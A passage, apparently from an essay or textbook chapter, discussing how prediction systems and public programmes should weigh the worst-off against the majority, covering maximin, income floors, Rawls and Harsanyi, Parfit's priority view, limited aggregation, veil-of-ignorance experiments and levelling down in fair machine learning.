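| 31 to 45 | Designs 2 and 3 | Design 2 |
| 46 to 50 | Design 3 | Design 3 |
| 51 or higher | None | No answer |

When no design passes, the city needs a further rule, and it could choose the design that leaves the fewest people below the floor. With a floor of 51, every design leaves the 100 members of B below it, so the city breaks the tie by comparing totals and chooses design 1. Raising the floor from 50 to 51 has therefore moved the city from the best design for B to the worst. If the city instead adds up how far people fall short, it stays with design 3, where the combined shortfall is 100 points.

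Above the floor, the rule again compares only total points. With a floor of 40, the city would prefer a design that gave A 69 and B 40 to design 2, even though it takes 5 points from each of the worst-off to give 1 point to everyone else. A floor works best when it marks a real change in people's lives, such as having enough food, and when the people setting it can justify its level without considering which design it favours.

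Several researchers have tried to get the benefits of maximin without its excessive sacrifices. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of mathematical methods for planning, describes rules that follow maximin until the sacrifice becomes unacceptable and rules that follow the plain sum until the inequality does. Chen and Hooker give a formula of the first type. It treats anyone within a set distance of the lowest score as having the lowest score, and subtracts that distance from everyone else's score.

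This compromise gives odd results for the city's designs. It picks design 1 if the distance is less than about 17.8 points and design 3 if it is greater, but never design 2. Under design 3, everyone's score is close to the lowest, so raising the lowest score counts as a gain for all 1,000 people, including the 900 who lose. Chen and Hooker themselves point out another weakness, which is that the actual scores of people near the bottom have no effect unless they are the very lowest. They have since developed a version that uses leximin instead. A developer should test a formula on a few invented cases like these before trusting it, which takes an afternoon.

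### When places are scarce

Priority is most contentious when there aren't enough places, as with the American hospital's care programme. Whoever allocates the places usually relies on predictions of who would benefit, and these are often better for some groups than for others. Bachmat and Livni Navon study how the rules work in this situation.

Suppose a city has 100 places on a programme for gifted children. Its two districts, North and South, have the same number of children and the same number who would do well on it. North's schools keep good records, so 80% of the children the city picks there succeed. South's schools keep poor records, so only 20% succeed. For simplicity, assume these rates stay the same however many children the city picks.

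| Rule | Places for North | Places for South | Successes in North | Successes in South | Total successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Sum of logarithms | 50 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Maximin | 20 | 80 | 16 | 16 | 32 |

The plain sum shuts South's children out because their schools keep bad records. Maximin favours equal numbers of successes, so it sends most of the places to the district where the city is worst at choosing. If South's success rate were 1% instead of 20%, maximin would leave only about two successes in the whole city. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that there is no limit to the share of total successes that maximin can lose in this way. They also prove that the sum of logarithms, which engineers call proportional fairness, keeps at least half of the successes when there are two groups of equal size. The guarantee changes when the groups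 are unequal, and it is weaker if the group with good records is small.

It's also unclear whether maximin helps the worst-off here. South is behind only in successes on this programme, and it could be the richer district. A city that wanted to give priority to poor children would have to look at their well-being as a whole, and might then favour North. In another of Bachmat and Livni Navon's examples, research funding committees find it harder to judge newly appointed academics than established ones. New academics may deserve a fair chance, but they aren't among the worst-off people in society.

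An alternative is to improve South's records or create more places. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares these two options for programmes that aim to find the people in greatest need. It measures success as the share of the worst-off that a programme reaches. Its simplest model assumes that outcomes and prediction errors both follow a bell curve. In that model, a programme that is looking for the worst-off fifth of the population, and has places for a fifth of the population, would reach about 44% of the worst-off fifth if its predictions explained a quarter of the variation in outcomes. Predictions that explained 45% of the variation would raise that to 54%. Doubling the number of places instead would raise it to 69%.

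Better prediction does the most good when the existing predictions explain almost nothing or almost everything. In between, where most real systems lie, extra capacity usually helps more. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found the same pattern in the records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers, where the aim was to identify those heading for long-term unemployment. The right choice still depends on cost. In the example above, doubling the places is better if it costs less than about twice as much as improving the predictions. Still, an agency that commissions a more accurate model may be paying for a better way to ration something it could have provided more of.

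Their measure has the same limits as a floor rule that counts heads, because reaching someone only just in the worst-off fifth counts as much as reaching the worst-off person in the country. It also assumes that picking someone by mistake does no harm, which is reasonable for an appointment with a careers adviser but not for everything institutions hand out.

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) use a hypothetical cancer drug as an example in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*. A patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 years of healthy life for each year with untreated cancer. The drug reduces that loss to zero if it causes no side effects, but doubles it to 0.8 years if it does. So the drug is worth taking only for patients who are more likely than not to avoid side effects. Suppose a smaller share of minority patients than majority patients meet that condition,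 and a hospital treats both groups at the same rate to be fair.

The hospital then has to treat some minority patients who should refuse the drug. A patient with a 30% chance of avoiding side effects would expect to lose 0.56 years with the drug, compared with 0.4 without it. If the number of doses is fixed, the hospital also has to turn away majority patients who would have benefited. Equal treatment rates make both groups worse off, which is an extreme case of levelling down. A maximin rule based on patients' health would avoid this, because it would never assign the minority more of a drug that harmed them.

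### Loans and the costliest error

Loans resemble the drug, since someone who borrows money and can't repay it may end up worse off than if the bank had refused. A test of these formulas can easily miss this harm. Chen and Hooker divided a fixed budget among loan applicants drawn from 1,000 German credit records. The plain sum favoured older applicants, whose predicted chance of repaying was higher. The sum of logarithms narrowed the gap between older and younger applicants, though it also reduced overall lending. But the experiment scored a loan that ended in default as zero, the same as no loan, so under its scoring a bigger loan could never leave anyone worse off.

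Buijsman's argument in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) centres on this harm. He begins by noting that fairness measures conflict. A bank could try to approve the same share of men and women, or to lend so that male and female borrowers default equally often. If women earn less on average, it generally can't do both. Developers therefore have to choose a measure, and mathematics can only identify the options.

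Buijsman bases his proposal on Rawls's difference principle, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. The principle concerns how well off they are in absolute terms, not relative to others. Rawls wrote about the basic arrangements of a whole society, but Buijsman thinks companies should follow the principle too, because a society can't live up to it if only the government tries. He concludes that developers should focus on the fairness measure whose errors most affect the welfare of the worst-off group, and should accept a less accurate system only if doing so makes that group better off.

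For loans, he argues that the most harmful error is approving someone who can't afford to repay. He calls this a false positive because he counts an approval, rather than a flag, as the positive. Suppose a loan raises a borrower's well-being by 10 points if she repays it and lowers it by 30 if she defaults. To equalise approval rates, a bank lends to 100 more people from the poorer group, each with a 60% chance of repaying. About 60 repay and gain 600 points in total, while about 40 default and lose 1,200, so the extra loans leave the group 600 points worse off. If a default lowered well-being by only 10 points, the same policy would leave the group 200 points better off.

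The real figures are harder to interpret. Buijsman discusses a study of American mortgage applications in which researchers trained one model in the ordinary way and another to reduce racial bias. The second model cut the gap in approval rates from 17.4 percentage points to 1.5. It approved 12,494 Black applicants instead of 4,722, and although their average loan fell from about $258,000 to $164,000, the total lent to them rose by more than $800 million. However, the overall rate of wrong approvals more than quadrupled. Buijsman suspects that the extra defaults left Black applicants worse off overall despite the increase in approvals, but this is a guess because the study did not report how many of them would have defaulted. He therefore concludes only that the loss of accuracy is justified if the group gains on balance and the bank stays solvent enough to keep lending.

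The most harmful error is different in other fields. When software helps to diagnose lung cancer, Buijsman expects a missed case to do more harm than a false alarm, as long as doctors run further tests before starting treatment. He would therefore compare how often the software misses the disease in each group. If the software made the final decision and patients went straight into chemotherapy, false alarms might do more harm.

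Buijsman also considers whether the worst-off in a hospital are the sickest patients or the poorest. He chooses the poorest, because Rawls was concerned with people's position in society as a whole. A hospital can still treat the most urgent cases first, since that policy is probably good for poor people too. But his choice means developers should check how a system affects people on low incomes, not only groups defined by race or gender, which get most of the attention in research on fairness.

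Buijsman makes an exception for decisions that control access to positions in society, such as jobs and university places. Rawls gave fair equality of opportunity precedence over the difference principle, so for these decisions Buijsman recommends comparing groups' success rates, sometimes after allowing for relevant differences between applicants. Even then, he would check the effect on people's absolute welfare, in case equal rates left the disadvantaged group further behind.

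Buijsman's argument gives a developer a reason for choosing one measure over another, which most fairness guidance doesn't. The argument is weakest where it moves from identifying the most harmful error to choosing a measure that compares groups. Suppose a bank wrongly approves 20% of the unreliable applicants in the poorer group and 10% in the richer one. It could equalise the rates by making more bad loans to the richer group, which would do nothing for the poorer one. Buijsman criticises another measure, which compares error rates across groups, for failing to capture absolute welfare, and the same criticism applies to equal rates of wrong approval. He also concedes that a bank could avoid wrong approvals by refusing nearly everyone.

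Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, give a practical reason for using statistical fairness measures instead of estimating the effect on welfare directly. Developers already have methods for building these measures into training, while it is harder to train a system to maximise its effect on people's finances. This is a good reason to use an error rate during training, but once the bank has several trained systems, it can estimate how each would affect the finances of its poorest applicants and choose on that basis.

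## The case for and against priority over majority benefit

Buijsman's advice to banks assumes that Rawls was right to judge arrangements by what they do for the least advantaged. A developer who follows it may have to tell some customers that they are losing money so that someone worse off can gain a smaller amount, and those customers can reasonably ask for a justification.

### Rawls's argument from the veil of ignorance

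In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) imagines people choosing principles for their whole society without knowing their own class, talents or aims in life. He calls this the original position. The choosers still know general facts about subjects such as psychology and economics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains. Each tries to do well for herself but can't choose rules that favour her because she doesn't know which ones would.

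The choosers begin with equal shares of income and wealth, since nobody can reasonably expect more or has a reason to accept less. But some inequalities could make everyone better off, for example if higher pay covers the cost of training that makes people more productive. The choosers have no reason to forbid these, because Rawls assumes they don't envy each other. They would reject an inequality that left someone below the equal share, since those who benefit least have, "so to speak, a veto". This leads to the difference principle, but Rawls puts equal basic liberties ahead of it, so nobody may trade those away for income.

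The veto alone doesn't justify the difference principle. Suppose equal shares would give everyone 40 points. One unequal system would give the worst-off 45 and everyone else 90, and another would give the worst-off 50 and everyone else 60. Everyone does better than 40 under both, so the veto excludes neither. The difference principle favours the second, but the choosers would need a reason to care that much about the worst position.

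Rawls finds that reason in maximin, which he treats here as a rule for one person choosing under uncertainty. His example has three decisions and three possible circumstances:

| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | −$700 | $800 | $1,200 |
| Decision 2 | −$800 | $700 | $1,400 |
| Decision 3 | $500 | $600 | $800 |

Maximin picks decision 3, because its worst outcome is a gain of $500. Rawls says this isn't a good rule for uncertain choices in general. He thinks it makes sense when the chooser can't estimate probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum she can guarantee, and might end up with something intolerable if she gambles. He argues that the original position has all three features. The choosers have no idea how likely each position is, and his principles guarantee them a satisfactory minimum. A society that maximised well-being,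 by contrast, might accept serious losses of liberty for some for the sake of benefits to others.

### Harsanyi's equal chances

The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar device in the 1950s and drawn a different conclusion, which he defends in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975). His chooser assumes that she is equally likely to become each member of society. In a society of n people, she has a 1/n chance of living each life, so her expected well-being equals the society's average well-being. If she wants the best prospects for herself, she picks the society with the highest average.

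Applied to the city's three benefits systems, this gives her a 90% chance of being in group A and a 10% chance of being in group B. Her expected score is 66 points under design 1, 65.7 under design 2 and 51.8 under design 3, so she chooses design 1. A maximin chooser chooses design 3, giving up about 14 points on average to get 50 points instead of 30 if she lands in group B.

Preferring design 1 to design 2 for the sake of 0.3 points may seem reckless, but Harsanyi argues that the scores should already reflect people's caution, because he measures well-being by the gambles people accept. If someone pays $5 for a one-in-1,000 chance of winning $1,000, he infers that the $1,000 matters to her at least 1,000 times as much as the $5. By the same method, if people refuse to risk design 1, a life scored at 30 is worse than the city supposed, and the city should lower the score. Some of the extra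 weight people want to give the worst-off may therefore correct for badly measured well-being. Rawls partly agrees, granting that maximising the average comes close to the difference principle if the choosers are very averse to risk.

Harsanyi also attacks maximin directly. Suppose you can have a dull job in New York or an excellent one in Chicago, but to take the Chicago job you would have to fly there tomorrow. The worst result of flying is death, so under maximin you should take the dull job, however safe the plane. Maximin would also rule out ever crossing a street. This example is not an objection to Rawls, who never recommended maximin for cases where people know the odds.

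Harsanyi's medical example is harder for Rawls. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy. The second has terminal cancer, and the drug would give him a few more months. The difference principle seems to favour the cancer patient because he is worse off, but Harsanyi says common sense favours the patient who would recover fully.

Rawls replied in 1974 that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for a society's main institutions and not for a doctor's decisions. Harsanyi called this reply "singularly inept". He argued that a government faces the same choice as a doctor when it decides whether scarce medical staff should go to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, but with several hundred thousand people on each side. He asked how many people must be involved before the principles of morality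 change.

Harsanyi is right that the size of a case can't determine whether the difference principle applies. Rawls's better defence is that he compares people's prospects over their whole lives. Poor people who don't yet know what illnesses they will get have better prospects in a society that gives a scarce drug to whoever would gain most from it, so the difference principle can allow that policy. But this defence brings back Harsanyi's reasoning, because it lets expected benefit decide between two equally poor patients.

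Rawls raises the objection that his principle could allow the rich to gain a billion dollars if the poorest gained a penny, and forbid it if the poorest lost a penny. He answers that such choices can't arise in real societies, because equal liberty and fair opportunity keep the gaps from growing that large. A city comparing software designs has no such protection, as the move from design 2 to design 3 showed.

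### What divides them

The two arguments differ on whether the chooser may assign probabilities to the positions she might occupy. Harsanyi lets her treat every position as equally likely. Rawls forbids this because he thinks a probability needs some basis in known facts, and the veil hides the relevant ones.

Harsanyi replies that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose you can choose between getting $100 if a candidate wins the next election and getting $100 if he loses. Whichever you pick, you act as if that result had at least a 50% chance. In the same way, he says, a person who follows maximin acts as if she were almost certain to get the worst position.

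The bet shows at most that a consistent person acts as if she had some probabilities, which needn't be equal. To make them equal, Harsanyi relies on the rule that cases we know nothing about are equally likely. He adds in a footnote that the equal chances can also be read as a moral principle that gives everyone's interests the same initial weight. On that reading the chooser isn't really gambling, and the average is favored largely because everyone was given equal weight from the start. Rawls similarly complains that the equal chances are an indirect way of stipulating the principle of average utility. Harsanyi could make the same complaint about Rawls, who decides what his choosers know and care about and picks conditions in which caution looks sensible.

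Rawls also objects that, while a gambler values each prize by her own preferences, Harsanyi's chooser has to value a monk's life by the monk's aims and a racing driver's life by the driver's, as if she had no aims of her own. Rawls doubts that an average of such values means anything. Harsanyi answers that everyone's preferences follow the same psychological laws, so with your biology and history he would want what you want. He also points out that we compare people's gains every day, for example when we decide which relative most needs our help. This second argument is stronger, and anyone who gives priority to the worst-off also has to make such comparisons to know who is worse off.

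Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, concludes that the two men disagree about moral ideals, not about a technical point in decision theory. That seems right. When one person takes a gamble, the same person might win or lose, but the members of group B get nothing from the 70 points that design 1 gives each member of group A. Harsanyi thinks the veil makes these two situations morally alike, and Rawls doesn't. Arneson, in *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism*, calls the result a standoff. He finds the argument for maximin unconvincing but thinks a simple sum is only one of many things morality might tell us to maximise.

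### Parfit's priority view

Derek Parfit offered an alternative, the prioritarian weighted sum, which doesn't need a veil of ignorance. In his lecture *Equality or Priority?* (1991), he compared well-being with money. An extra £100 does less for someone who already has a lot, and he argued that an extra unit of well-being likewise matters less morally when it goes to someone whose life is already good.

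Parfit's priority view doesn't treat inequality as bad in itself, so it implies that there is nothing good in levelling down. He compared the worse-off to people at high altitude, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived lower down. In *Relative priority*, Buchak (2022) prefers a version in which a person's rank matters. In her example of a three-person society, the lowest person's units of well-being count five times, the middle person's three times and the highest person's once. For a person at a given level of well-being, Parfit would give a gain the same importance whatever her rank in society, while Buchak would give it less if she were the best-off than if she were the worst-off.

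The priority view avoids the extremes of maximin, but the argument for it rests mostly on the common judgment that Dolores should get the ice cream. Someone who doesn't share that judgment will find Parfit less persuasive than Rawls.

### One life and several lives

Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Others*, object that the priority view treats a trade-off within one life like a trade-off between separate people. Suppose a woman has a 50% chance of developing a mild condition, which would leave her with a well-being of 80, and a 50% chance of developing a severe one, which would leave her at 20. Before she knows which she has, she must choose between a treatment that would raise her from 80 to 90 if the condition is mild and one that would raise her from 20 to 30 if it is severe. Both offer the same chance of the same gain, so she has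 no reason of self-interest to prefer either.

A stranger who chooses for her also seems to have no reason to prefer one treatment. But the priority view says that ten points matter more at 20 than at 80, so the stranger should choose the treatment for the severe condition. Now suppose there are two people, one certain to have the mild condition and one certain to have the severe one. Most of us think the stranger should help the second person. Otsuka and Voorhoeve conclude that the reason must be the conflict between two people, one of whom is worse off. The priority view misses this because it gives the same answer in both cases.

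Parfit answered them in *Another Defence of the Priority View* (2012). A prioritarian can accept the verdict about the single patient. If her condition turns out to be severe, the stranger will have helped her when she most needed help, and it isn't obvious that a stranger must care only about her odds. The prioritarian could also limit the extra weight to conflicts between people, but would then have to explain why a benefit's importance depends on whether anyone else is involved. Buchak's version seems to escape the objection because a person on her own has no rank, but Buchak sets gambles aside in her paper.

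The distinction between one life and several is also less clear when many people face the same risk. If 1,000 patients each had a 50% chance of the severe condition, about 500 would develop it. Each patient would have been indifferent between the treatments beforehand, but a health service that chose the one for mild cases would leave about 500 people at 20 points to raise the others from 80 to 90.

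The objection makes it important for a designer to know who will bear a system's errors. If errors fell on users at random, each user would face the same risk and might reasonably accept it for the benefits. In the police searches, the risk was far higher for Black women than for white men, so the people who gain from the software are largely different from the people who bear its errors.

### Many small gains against one grave harm

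Otsuka and Voorhoeve's patients gain equal amounts. The priority view faces a different difficulty when a great many people gain a little and one person loses a lot, because it still adds up everyone's gains and losses. In T. M. Scanlon's example from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), a technician called Jones is trapped under equipment in a television transmitter room and is receiving very painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. His injuries won't get worse if his rescuers wait an hour until the match ends. Scanlon thinks they must rescue him now, however many people are watching.

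Suppose the hour does Jones 1,000 units of harm and the interruption does each viewer a tenth of a unit. If every unit counts equally, more than 10,000 viewers outweigh Jones. If harm to Jones counts 100 times as much because he is so badly off, it takes more than a million viewers, and the audience for a World Cup match is usually much bigger than that. Whatever fixed weight his harm gets, a large enough audience will outweigh it.

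One response is to reject adding up different people's losses. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek describes a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. He would toss a coin. He argues that nobody suffers five deaths, and that each of the six stands to lose everything that matters to them. Few philosophers accept this conclusion. Scanlon objects that if one life balances another, a second person in danger on one side must make some difference, or her life counts for nothing.

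Limited aggregation is an attempt to keep both judgments. In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), Voorhoeve proposes that we add up people's claims, but count a claim only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. On this view, five lives outweigh one, but no number of interrupted matches outweighs Jones's agony.

Under limited aggregation, an hour saved on a form isn't comparable to losing housing benefit, so it wouldn't matter how many applicants saved an hour with the council's form-filling tool if even one person lost her home as a result. But 15 hours of corrections may well be comparable to an hour saved, and then the council should count the people on each side. Limited aggregation also protects the people most affected by a decision, rather than the worst-off, whom Rawls and Parfit argue should come first. Jones has a claim because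 of what is happening to him now, and he would have the same claim if he were rich.

The view has two serious problems. The first is that its pairwise rankings can be circular. Suppose a rescuer can save one person's life, a thousand people's legs or a million people's fingers. Suppose also that losing legs is comparable to dying, and losing fingers to losing legs, but losing fingers is not comparable to dying. If she compares the options in pairs, she should save the legs over the life, the fingers over the legs and the life over the fingers. Voorhoeve accepts that the right choice between two options can depend on what else is available, but this is awkward for a designer, whose list of options is rarely complete.

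The other problem is risk. Suppose a navigation app saves ten million drivers a minute a day but sends them along routes where one more of them will die each year. Most drivers would accept a one-in-ten-million risk of death to save six hours a year, though none would accept certain death for it, and they take bigger risks when they drive to a more distant shop. A defender of limited aggregation can consider each driver's risk in advance and allow the app, or consider the eventual death and forbid it. Considering risks in advance seems better when the risk is tiny and falls evenly on the people who benefit. It is much less convincing when everyone can predict which group the victims will come from.

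### A maximin rule for self-driving cars

In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), Derek Leben applies Rawls to a car that can't avoid a collision but can choose between manoeuvres. He proposes that the car estimate each person's chance of survival under each manoeuvre and choose the one where the lowest chance is highest. He argues that people would agree to this rule if they didn't know which person at the scene they would be.

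In *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), Geoff Keeling replies that the rule gives too much weight to the worst-off. Suppose a car will hit one person with a 40% chance of surviving if it goes straight, or ten people with a 41% chance each if it swerves. Maximin favors swerving because the lowest chance of survival is then 41% rather than 40%. But swerving raises the expected number of deaths from 0.6 to 5.9. The choice also depends on a difference of one percentage point, which is much smaller than the likely error in any estimate a car could make in a fraction of a second.

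The veil of ignorance doesn't support the rule here either. Someone who knew she was one of the eleven, but not which one, would have a 95% chance of surviving if the car went straight and a 46% chance if it swerved. Unlike the people in Rawls's original position, she knows the odds, so his own conditions for using maximin don't hold. Limited aggregation also favors going straight, because the two sides face almost the same risk of death and so the number of people on each side matters.

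Leben's maximin rule does better in other cases. Suppose one manoeuvre would certainly kill one person, while the other would give each of 30 people a 5% chance of dying. Minimising expected deaths favours the first manoeuvre, with 1 expected death against 1.5. Maximin favours the second, because no one faces more than a 5% risk. Many people would side with maximin here. That gives designers a reason to take the worst-off person's risk seriously, but not to ignore everyone else's.

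### The majority's case

The case for majority benefit starts from the idea that each person counts once. Giving extra weight to one group's gains means giving less weight to everyone else's, and those other people may not be privileged. If the extra weight is large enough, a bus driver loses out to a cleaner who is only slightly worse off. Harsanyi says we should resist a code that discriminates against people's legitimate needs because they are healthy, or rich, or simply not "desperately poor".

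Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose a hospital group treats 900,000 majority patients and 100,000 minority patients a year, and has software that detects dangerous infections early. The software would save 30 lives per 100,000 majority patients but only 10 per 100,000 minority patients, because its training data included fewer minority patients. Another year's work would raise the minority figure to 30.

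Launching now would save 280 lives in the first year, 10 of them in the minority. If the group can launch now and still improve the software, it should. But it may not be able to, perhaps because the developer will lose interest once the product is sold. In that case, waiting loses 280 lives and then saves 20 more each year, all in the minority, so it takes 14 years to make up the loss. The minority alone would be better off after six months. Over the first five years after the delay, the minority gains a net 90 lives and the majority loses 270, so the group should wait only if it counts a minority life as worth more than three majority lives. Limited aggregation doesn't strengthen the case for waiting, because the harm on both sides is death.

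The majority also includes vulnerable people. If 15% of the hospital group's majority patients are poor, that is 135,000 people, more than the entire minority. Some of the crime victims whom police searches protect are Black women, and some are much worse off than the people the software wrongly flags. A developer who puts a marginalised group first without asking who is in the majority can harm more badly-off people than she helps.

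This argument is strong when the benefits to the many are as serious as the harms to the few, and when the system still helps the people it serves worst. It is weaker for the council's form, where the many save an hour. It is weaker still if the hospital software would cause ten deaths in the minority instead of preventing ten, since many people think a hospital may not kill some patients to save others. The argument also relies on forecasts, which often come from the people who want to launch. The police could count their lost leads immediately, but nobody was counting the people they had wrongly questioned.

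### What people choose behind a veil

Rawls and Harsanyi both make claims about what people would choose, and researchers have tried to test them. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies that recruited 2,508 people in Britain and analysed 2,101 of them. Each participant harvested trees in a field as part of a group of four, and believed the other three members were people, though they were computer programs. Some fields had many more trees than others, and a participant's bonus depended on her harvest. Participants chose which of two principles an AI assistant would follow. It could collect as many trees as possible by helping in the richest fields, or it could collect trees for the most disadvantaged players.

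Half of the design is a comparison group. Some participants chose before they knew their field and others chose afterwards.

| Study | What was different | Recruits | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic task | 239 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | Same task, more people | 890 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | Real-time game | 891 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were programs | 253 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
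| 5 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 235 | No significant effect |

An odds ratio of 2.6 means that if people who knew their position were evenly split, about 72% of those behind the veil would choose to help the worst-off. The two large studies are a better guide than the first, whose ratio of 9.3 is very imprecise. The ratios compare people behind the veil with people who knew their position, some of whom would earn more under the other principle. They therefore measure how much ignorance changes people's choices, not how popular the principle of helping the worst-off is. Weidinger and colleagues do report that most people behind the veil chose that principle. They call it prioritarian but define it as maximising the lowest outcome, which is maximin.

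Harsanyi's chooser would have picked the largest harvest. Fear of a bad result probably doesn't explain why most people didn't, since the harvest bonus was at most £1.50. In the first study, participants' attitudes to risk explained 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and whether they mentioned fairness explained 51.2%. But participants gave their reasons after choosing, so they may have been justifying their choices. The fourth study is also puzzling, because the veil still had an effect when participants knew there was nobody else to be fair to.

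After the harvest, participants received a new field at random and said which principle they would choose for another round. In the second study, 66% of people who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off, and who now stood to lose by it, stuck with their choice. Only 29% of those who had chosen the largest harvest did so when their interests changed. Weidinger and colleagues regard this as a sign that people endorse helping the worst-off on reflection. However, the extra round was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by sticking with their choice.

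### Groups that prefer a floor

Participants in those studies had only two options, and earlier experiments suggest that many of them would have liked a third. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, tested Rawls's predictions that people behind a veil would agree unanimously and would choose the difference principle. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, describe experiments with students in the United States, Canada and Poland. Groups of five discussed four principles for distributing income: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average above a guaranteed floor, or maximise the average while limiting the gap between top and bottom. In most of the experiments, chance then decided which income each student received.

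Nearly all the groups agreed on a principle. Of the 81 that did, one chose to maximise the lowest income, ten chose to maximise the average, and about 78% chose an income floor. The North American groups set the floor at a little over $10,000 a year on average, roughly the poverty line in the experiment, and the Polish groups set it at nearly $20,000. Students said that everyone should have the basics, but they worried that a high floor would discourage work.

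This is evidence against both Rawls and Harsanyi as predictors of what people choose. It also suggests that some of Weidinger and colleagues' participants chose to help the worst-off because that was the closest available option to a guaranteed minimum. But neither experiment recreates the situation Rawls described. In the practice rounds, an imaginary income of $10,000 was worth one real dollar, so nobody risked an intolerable outcome.

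A 2026 version replaced the students with AI agents. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, told language models to act as college students and had them debate the same four principles. They compared the results with 34 of the human groups:

| | Lowest income | Average | Average with a floor | Average with a limited gap | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
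| Human groups (34) | 1 | 1 | 23 | 2 | 7 |
| AI groups, main test (33) | 0 | 1 | 29 | 0 | 3 |
| AI groups, Chinese models (33) | 14 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| AI groups, American models (33) | 4 | 2 | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| AI groups, Spanish (34) | 0 | 0 | 17 | 2 | 15 |

In the main test, which used Google's models, the agents agreed with the students, and they agreed with each other even more often than the students did. With a set of Chinese models, almost as many groups chose Rawls's principle as chose the floor. When the agents used Spanish, nearly half the groups failed to agree. The models' training data probably includes a great deal about Rawls, and perhaps about this experiment, so their agreement with the students is not independent evidence for a floor. The agents also received only imaginary money and could not be poor.

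### From choices to justice

Frohlich and Oppenheimer think their results carry moral weight. They argue that if an experiment makes people reason impartially, a principle on which very different people agree has some claim to be fair. The students' backgrounds and attitudes didn't predict what the groups chose, which is good evidence that the floor's popularity doesn't come from one kind of student. But all the participants were students, and impartial people can still be mistaken, for instance about how much a guaranteed income discourages work.

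Weidinger and colleagues make the more modest claim that evidence like theirs can inform a debate about values but can't settle it. Experiments can show which principles people will accept before they know how they will fare, and whether they keep to them afterwards. A public body has good reason to care about both, because people resist rules they think are unfair. An experiment can also refute the claim that everyone would choose a certain principle, though Rawls and Harsanyi can reply that they were describing fully rational choosers, not students with a few dollars at stake.

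The fifth harvesting study shows how hard it is to draw a moral conclusion from people's choices. When the principles were presented without verbal descriptions, participants could still see from charts who would get what, but the veil no longer had a significant effect. The analysis included only 196 people, so it could have missed a moderate effect. If the wording did make a difference, the phrase "most disadvantaged" may have helped people notice a moral reason that a bar chart obscures, or it may have nudged them towards the answer that sounded kinder. To know which, we would already need to know whether helping the worst-off was the better choice.

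## Designing prediction systems for the worst-off group

A developer who has decided to put the worst-off first has to turn that decision into an instruction a training program can follow. The usual instruction is to equalise some error rate across groups. A developer can do this without helping the group with the most errors, by making more errors about everyone else.

Researchers who build prediction systems often say "worst-off group" when they mean the group with the highest error rate. "Worst-served" is a better name, since the members of that group may be rich and healthy.

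### The cheapest way to close a gap

Suppose a hospital's software reads scans and flags possible cancers. Among the patients with cancer, 1,000 belong to the majority and 100 to a minority. The software finds 900 of the majority's cancers (90%) and 70 of the minority's (70%). The hospital asks the developer to equalise these rates while keeping the total number of errors as low as possible.

She could level up by flagging more minority patients. The software reads their scans poorly, so she might have to flag another 200 to find 20 more cancers. That would remove 20 missed cancers and add 180 false alarms, a net rise of 160 errors. She could also level down by no longer flagging the 320 majority patients whose predictions are least certain. If 200 of them have cancer, this would add 200 missed cancers and remove 120 false alarms, a net rise of 80 errors.

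| | Majority cancers found | Minority cancers found | Change in total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | 900 of 1,000 | 70 of 100 | |
| Levelling up | 900 of 1,000 | 90 of 100 | +160 |
| Levelling down | 700 of 1,000 | 70 of 100 | +80 |

Levelling down is better by the hospital's own standard of total errors, which counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as one error each. But it leaves 200 more people with undetected cancer and helps nobody in the minority. A larger majority makes levelling down less attractive by that standard, because each percentage point the majority loses affects more people. Levelling down produces fewer total errors when the minority's remaining cancers are very hard to find, which is also when the minority most needs better software.

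Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, examined how levelling down arises across the field. They write that most researchers define fairness as shrinking the gaps between groups while preserving as much of the original accuracy as possible. That definition doesn't require anyone to end up better off. They also found that researchers don't do the measurement, reporting or analysis needed to justify levelling down. If the hospital scanned 100,000 patients, a report that gave only the gap and the overall accuracy would make the change look like a success, with the gap falling from 20 points to zero and accuracy falling by less than a tenth of a point.

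Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute give an example from bail decisions. A court can narrow the gap between two groups' risk scores by relabelling some low-risk defendants in the better-served group as high-risk. Some of those people then lose the chance to wait for trial at home, where they could prepare a better defence, and the disadvantaged group gains nothing.

The people who pay for a smaller gap may even be the minority. A popular method called reweighting gives each training record a weight, chosen so that group membership and the outcome look unrelated:

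weight = (share of people in the group × share of people with the outcome) ÷ share of people with both

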